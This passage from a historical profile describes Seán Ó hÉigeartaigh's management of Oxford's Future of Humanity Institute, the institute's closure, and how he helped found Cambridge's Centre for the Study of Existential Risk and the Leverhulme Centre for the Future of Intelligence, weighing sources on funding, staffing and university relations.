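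The budget is harder to check because Sandberg's report gives totals for each funder but no annual figures. If four or five people cost £55,000 to £77,000 each in 2011, FHI would have spent between £220,000 and £385,000 that year. The budget must have started below £350,000 to have more than doubled by 2014. Most of the estimated range is below that, so the budget probably did more than double.

It is unclear how much of the growth was due to him. He can hardly have raised the Oxford Martin money, since he came to Oxford to manage the programme it paid for. By his own account, he moved into fundraising in January 2013. He claims in his CV that he led successful bids worth more than £6 million from then on, but this total includes grants for Cambridge. The clearest case of growth he helped bring about is the Amlin money, which paid for two of the support staff.

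The CV also credits him with raising research output. In April 2014 he told Beckstead that a typical researcher produced about four papers a year as single or main author. FHI was already prolific before he came. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, when it had about four researchers, including Bostrom. That is roughly six per researcher per year, though the count may include papers on which they weren't the main authors. Publication counts are a poor measure of what FHI gained from better management, because it wrote some of those papers to satisfy funders and not because the subject mattered most to it.

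### Monthly meetings with the Faculty

FHI's grants and appointments had to go through the Faculty of Philosophy. In April 2024, former staff discussed Sandberg's final report in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum and disagreed about who had damaged FHI's relationship with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts there as Sean_o_h, gave his own account.

When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, people at FHI blamed the Faculty's head of administration for thwarting everything they wanted to do. He went to meet the administrator and arranged monthly meetings to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had given the administrator a great deal of extra work. Afterwards, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once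 worked on Easter Monday to sort out an urgent visa problem.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that an institute with unusual ideas should be easy to deal with in other ways. He thought FHI had been right to protect its intellectual independence but had also resisted many procedures that would have made little difference to its research. This wasted its own time and the Faculty's, and used up goodwill it needed for more important disputes. Ough's undated examples of the friction include staff using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. In another, FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and failed to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the bill.

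He also disliked that FHI praised administrators for working extremely long hours instead of fixing the cause, and says this contributed to his leaving. He believes he partly repaired relations with the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a while.

Carrick Flynn, another former FHI administrator, agreed with him on this last point. He called Ó hÉigeartaigh an unsung hero who had helped build FHI and keep it alive, partly by handling the Faculty carefully. But Flynn put more of the blame on the university, saying "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's staff jokingly made this a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford".

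Flynn's support makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's account somewhat more credible because the two disagreed about the blame. However, Flynn was working at FHI in 2017, after Ó hÉigeartaigh had left, and may have known about the earlier years mostly from others. No account from the head of administration has been found, so the story of the monthly meetings depends on what Ó hÉigeartaigh remembered about ten years later.

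His success also had a weakness, because when a manager takes over the director's meetings, the institute's relations with its university depend on that manager and whoever comes next. Ough reports that Bostrom, by all accounts, spent little time on relations with the Faculty. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university.

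### Why FHI closed

FHI grew to around 40 staff after Ó hÉigeartaigh left. The Faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire as fast as the new funding allowed, and much of the £13.3 million grant stayed unspent. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Publicly, the university said only that it regularly considered the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute. The Faculty's chair from 2018 declined to comment to Ough, so most of what is known about the Faculty's side comes from other people.

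Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty's culture clashed with FHI's. The Faculty, he said, thought in terms of hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years and then hiring a replacement, whereas FHI wanted to recruit quickly and change direction. He wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were accumulating. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide, but accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult.

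Sandberg criticised both Oxford and FHI. He described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admitted that FHI had invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), which *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes, he compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole.

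Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's handling of the Faculty was probably the biggest single cause. He accepted that Oxford's administration was poor and had at times behaved very badly, but he thought it was no worse than one should expect from an institution of its age and size. He argued that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from Oxford's reputation.

The Global Priorities Institute, which also studies very large questions, survived in the same Faculty. This gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's account some support, since the Faculty could evidently tolerate an institute of this general kind. But Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, which fits Bostrom's account of a cultural clash equally well.

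Ó hÉigeartaigh saw events at FHI first-hand from 2011 to 2015, and the monthly meetings are good evidence that ordinary courtesy and correct procedure could solve many of its problems while it had about a dozen staff. His view of the freeze and the closure is mostly inference. By then FHI was three times as large, the Faculty had a new chair, and both sides had years of grievances. He tried to find solutions with Oxford as late as 2022, but he described no dispute from those years in the same detail. He also acknowledged that frustration might affect his judgement, and that what worked in his time might not have been possible later.

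In FHI's last years, its senior staff discussed letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute. This went further than the division of work that Ó hÉigeartaigh had aimed for in 2013, and it never happened. They also explored leaving the university, but didn't want to give up the connection with Oxford. Other options were moving to one of the university's colleges or to the physics faculty, and some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the move to physics.

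## Setting up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

From 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked for CSER. It took the centre almost three years to get from a well-publicised announcement to a team of researchers. He managed the centre for most of that time, at first on loan from Oxford.

### Famous founders and no staff

CSER began with a chance meeting between Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found Skype. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society who had published a book about catastrophic risks in 2003. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a centre to study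 extinction risks from technologies such as AI and biotechnology.

Price wanted the centre in Cambridge because he thought an old and famous university could make its subject respectable. The subject sounded like science fiction, and he argued that if serious researchers avoided it for that reason, their avoidance was itself a danger.

In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on LessWrong, a reader went through 16 news stories and found that 11 mentioned the *Terminator* films and 8 carried a picture from them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who introduced himself as FHI's project manager, explained that the founders had planned the publicity and that CSER had published nothing because it did not yet exist in practice. It had founders, "but nobody's employed", and was still collecting seed money. He had no official role in it yet.

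### The European bid

Price then approached FHI about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council, an EU funder of academic research, to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were the lead applicants. The grant would have paid for CSER's first research team and for joint work with FHI. It would have funded a director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. The grant was probably worth about £5 million, because Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead the programme would cost that much.

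The bid passed two rounds but failed in the final one. Ó hÉigeartaigh had told supporters about it in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. When a reader asked how it had gone, he replied that the reviewers had ranked it very highly but that it was "always a long shot". The applicants had asked for a lot of money for something outside the traditional academic disciplines. A few months later he told Beckstead that the Council had nearly approved it. Both descriptions are his, and he was one of the people behind the bid. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in autumn 2013 was also ranked highly but failed.

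With the European money, CSER would have started hiring a full team in spring 2014. Its first new researchers arrived in September 2015, so not getting the money delayed it by more than a year.

### A manager on loan

CSER needed someone to write the applications because its founders all had other full-time commitments. In 2013 Tallinn gave £60,000 in seed money, part of which paid for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. FHI could use this payment to hire part-time help to cover the work he no longer had time for. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and handle its logistics. Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager, expecting to serve for six to twelve months.

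One LessWrong reader found it strange that the founders didn't pay for the centre themselves or volunteer their time. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that they were already doing both, but that Price and Rees weren't rich enough to fund a research centre and Tallinn was also supporting FHI and other organisations. He added that money from respected academic funders would look better than money from the founders. Rees and Price could reach advisers and policymakers whom he couldn't, he said, so it made more sense for him to answer the emails, draft the applications and deal with the bureaucracy. Tallinn had been helping with the website, and Ó hÉigeartaigh intended to end most of that work.

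This was the division of labour he was trying to arrange for Bostrom at FHI. It also meant that FHI was lending out a manager when it was short of them. FHI had decided that a second centre was worth this because it valued the research CSER would do, the reputation a Cambridge centre would bring to the field, and the influence of people like Rees on policy and public opinion.

By April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing his time on CSER from 30 per cent to 80 per cent, which left one day a week for FHI. A further £24,000 had made it possible for him to work in Cambridge on the other four days. CSER also had a pledge of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last three years, and needed another £20,000 a year on top of this to fund a postdoctoral post.

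Together these sums came to £234,000 over several years, and CSER had already spent some of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a proper first phase would cost £1.5 to £2 million, enough for a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years. To start at all, CSER needed something close to that, with a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of postdocs. A single postdoc working for a few years would barely test the idea. The small sums could still help attract a grant, because one interested foundation usually paid only half the cost of a project, and CSER could offer its donations towards the other half.

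CSER did some work before it had researchers. Rees was organising two workshops on emerging technologies for senior scientists and policymakers. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a case study on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser.

### The move to Cambridge

Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's executive director in October 2014 and kept his FHI post until April 2015. FHI already had 12 of the 16 staff he claims by April 2014, so most of FHI's growth came before he moved mainly to CSER. If he did drop to one day a week in spring 2014, only the last four joined afterwards.

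Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in his CV that a director of research and a director of operations took over his FHI duties, but he doesn't name them. The director of operations remains unidentified, but the director of research was very probably Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whom The Conversation's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* lists in that role at FHI. He had earlier been academic project manager for the collaboration with the insurer Amlin, according to *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. If he was the successor, he already knew the job from working on that collaboration, which had helped fund FHI through its lean years.

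By 2015 CSER had its money. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists four grants:

| Project | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | £1.8 million | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy, with Oxford | £1 million | Probably the Future of Life Institute |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8 million | Several, unnamed |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3 million | Unnamed |

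The largest award was $2,744,668 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for October 2015 to September 2018, according to the funder's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. That was £1.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, well within the range he had given Beckstead for a real start. The guess about the AI policy centre is based on the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

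The four grants add up to £3.9 million, almost two-thirds of the £6 million that Ó hÉigeartaigh says he took the lead in raising from 2013. He was a co-investigator on all four, so he shared responsibility with more senior colleagues, including Price, who directed the Templeton project.

CSER began recruiting in March 2015. *New research vacancies at CSER* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015) advertised up to four postdoc positions and invited applicants to propose their own projects. CSER hired three people: Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google; Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory; and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in spotting emerging risks early. In October the University of Cambridge (2015) advertised four more posts. Three were for research that the Templeton project had already defined, including a study of whether the habits of science itself make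 it bad at managing extreme risks. The fourth was for an academic project manager, the kind of job Ó hÉigeartaigh had first done at FHI. He called this role CSER's biggest bottleneck.

Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) that CSER had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. He named seven besides Price and himself, and another was due in September, so the total depends on who is counted. Either way, CSER had nearly as many researchers after a year of hiring as FHI had after more than eight years. As had been the case at FHI, most of CSER's grants did not pay for managers or administrators, and nearly all of its funding would end in September 2018.

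### Two centres for AI

Oxford and Cambridge continued to work together after the European bid failed. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he helped develop two further centres. The first was the joint AI policy centre of 2015, which became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The Future of Humanity Institute's *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* records that the institute hired two researchers for it, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage. Brundage had spoken at AGI-Impacts in 2012.

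The second was much larger. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, more than two and a half times the value of CSER's four grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues at CSER had developed the proposal, as he explained in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015). Price was to direct the centre, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

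The new centre would be independent of CSER and would study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, as well as the long-term safety of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought its ten years of funding was one of its most important features, because it would let good researchers expect a lasting career in the field. FHI's researchers, by contrast, had often faced gaps between grants.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's part in this is fairly well documented. Cambridge's press release names him as the person with whom the university developed the proposal. But Price also credited CRASSH, and the bid had considerable strengths besides careful management, including the involvement of Russell and Bostrom.

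### Which model worked better?

Nine years later, in the online discussion that followed FHI's closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of Bostrom's management led to an argument about his own. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was very glad Bostrom had not followed Ó hÉigeartaigh's path in Cambridge. In his view, FHI had stayed independent and kept producing important ideas for longer than any comparable institution, whereas others had given in to outside pressure and become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He thought that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre had done more harm than good, and he suspected that an institute that was easier for Oxford to work with would have been less valuable.

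Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he had never had Bostrom's freedom. Bostrom founded his institute and ran it as a professor. Ó hÉigeartaigh was "nowhere near being a professor", and CSER already had a board of senior academics, most of whom had not worked in the field and saw it quite differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his stayed in the background. He had taken the job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. In 2015 he realized how much the job might limit his influence on the research and talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. He wrote that, in hindsight, if his aim had been to carry out his own vision, he would have done better to remain a researcher, become a professor and start something smaller later.

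He did not agree that the Cambridge centres had been bad for the world, though he said professional constraints limited what he could say about them. He also conceded to Habryka that, in Bostrom's place, he would have lacked the courage to make some of the right decisions that Bostrom made.

Documents from 2013 to 2018 support his account of his position. Price was the named director or lead on the most important grants, and CSER planned its early projects around its professors' interests, such as ethics with Dasgupta. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the first grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of who led the centre, and that he expected to move towards science and technology. But he had also helped shape this arrangement. When he spoke to Beckstead in 2014, he was managing the effort to add influential people to CSER's advisory boards, which was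 its second priority after raising money.

His reluctance and the conversation about resigning are harder to check, because only he and Bostrom could confirm them and Bostrom took no part in the exchange. Both are consistent with FHI's enthusiasm for a Cambridge centre.

Habryka's case is weaker on harm than on independence. When other participants asked him what CSER had done wrong, he gave no examples. He offered to explain in a call and accepted an old grant evaluation of his as a starting point, but said he had since changed his mind about parts of it. He held that people shouldn't need to document criticism more thoroughly than praise. That may be a reasonable rule for a forum, but it doesn't give outsiders the evidence they need to assess his criticism.

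Cambridge's submission to the 2021 REF, the UK's assessment of university research, credits CSER with getting governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential risk, and with creating a parliamentary group on future generations. Universities write these submissions to earn funding, so this one was bound to be flattering. It is decent evidence that CSER was active in policy, but little evidence of how good its ideas were.

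The charge that CSER was more conventional than FHI has some merit. When Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised the Templeton posts, he said that CSER expected to hire mainly academics with doctorates, because it was building its reputation inside a traditional university. But FHI had started similarly. Sandberg recalls that its early staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and that its candidates had to satisfy outside faculty members on the appointment panels. In 2016 CSER was in its first year of real research, so it is unfair to compare it with the FHI that produced *Superintelligence*, and Habryka did not say which years he had in mind.

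After talking privately to other people from FHI, he wrote that he had more sympathy with the worry that FHI's history was becoming a story with the university as the only villain, but he did not withdraw what he had said about CSER.

### After 2016

CSER continued beyond its deadline of September 2018. In March of that year, the Newton Trust awarded it £668,145 over five years towards salaries (*Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting*, 2018). It is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

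Ó hÉigeartaigh led CSER's main research projects from 2015 to 2020 and was its acting director from 2021 to 2023, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Matthew Connelly succeeded him in July 2023 in a five-year post. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* states that CSER could not have recruited a director without the institute's money.

As of 2026 he directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term effects and governance of AI run jointly by CSER and the Leverhulme Centre, both of which he helped to set up. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by the London defence think tank RUSI, gives the same post. He does mostly research and policy work on the governance of the most advanced AI systems and on cooperation with researchers in China. He also co-chairs the programme on international AI governance at the World AI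 Conference.
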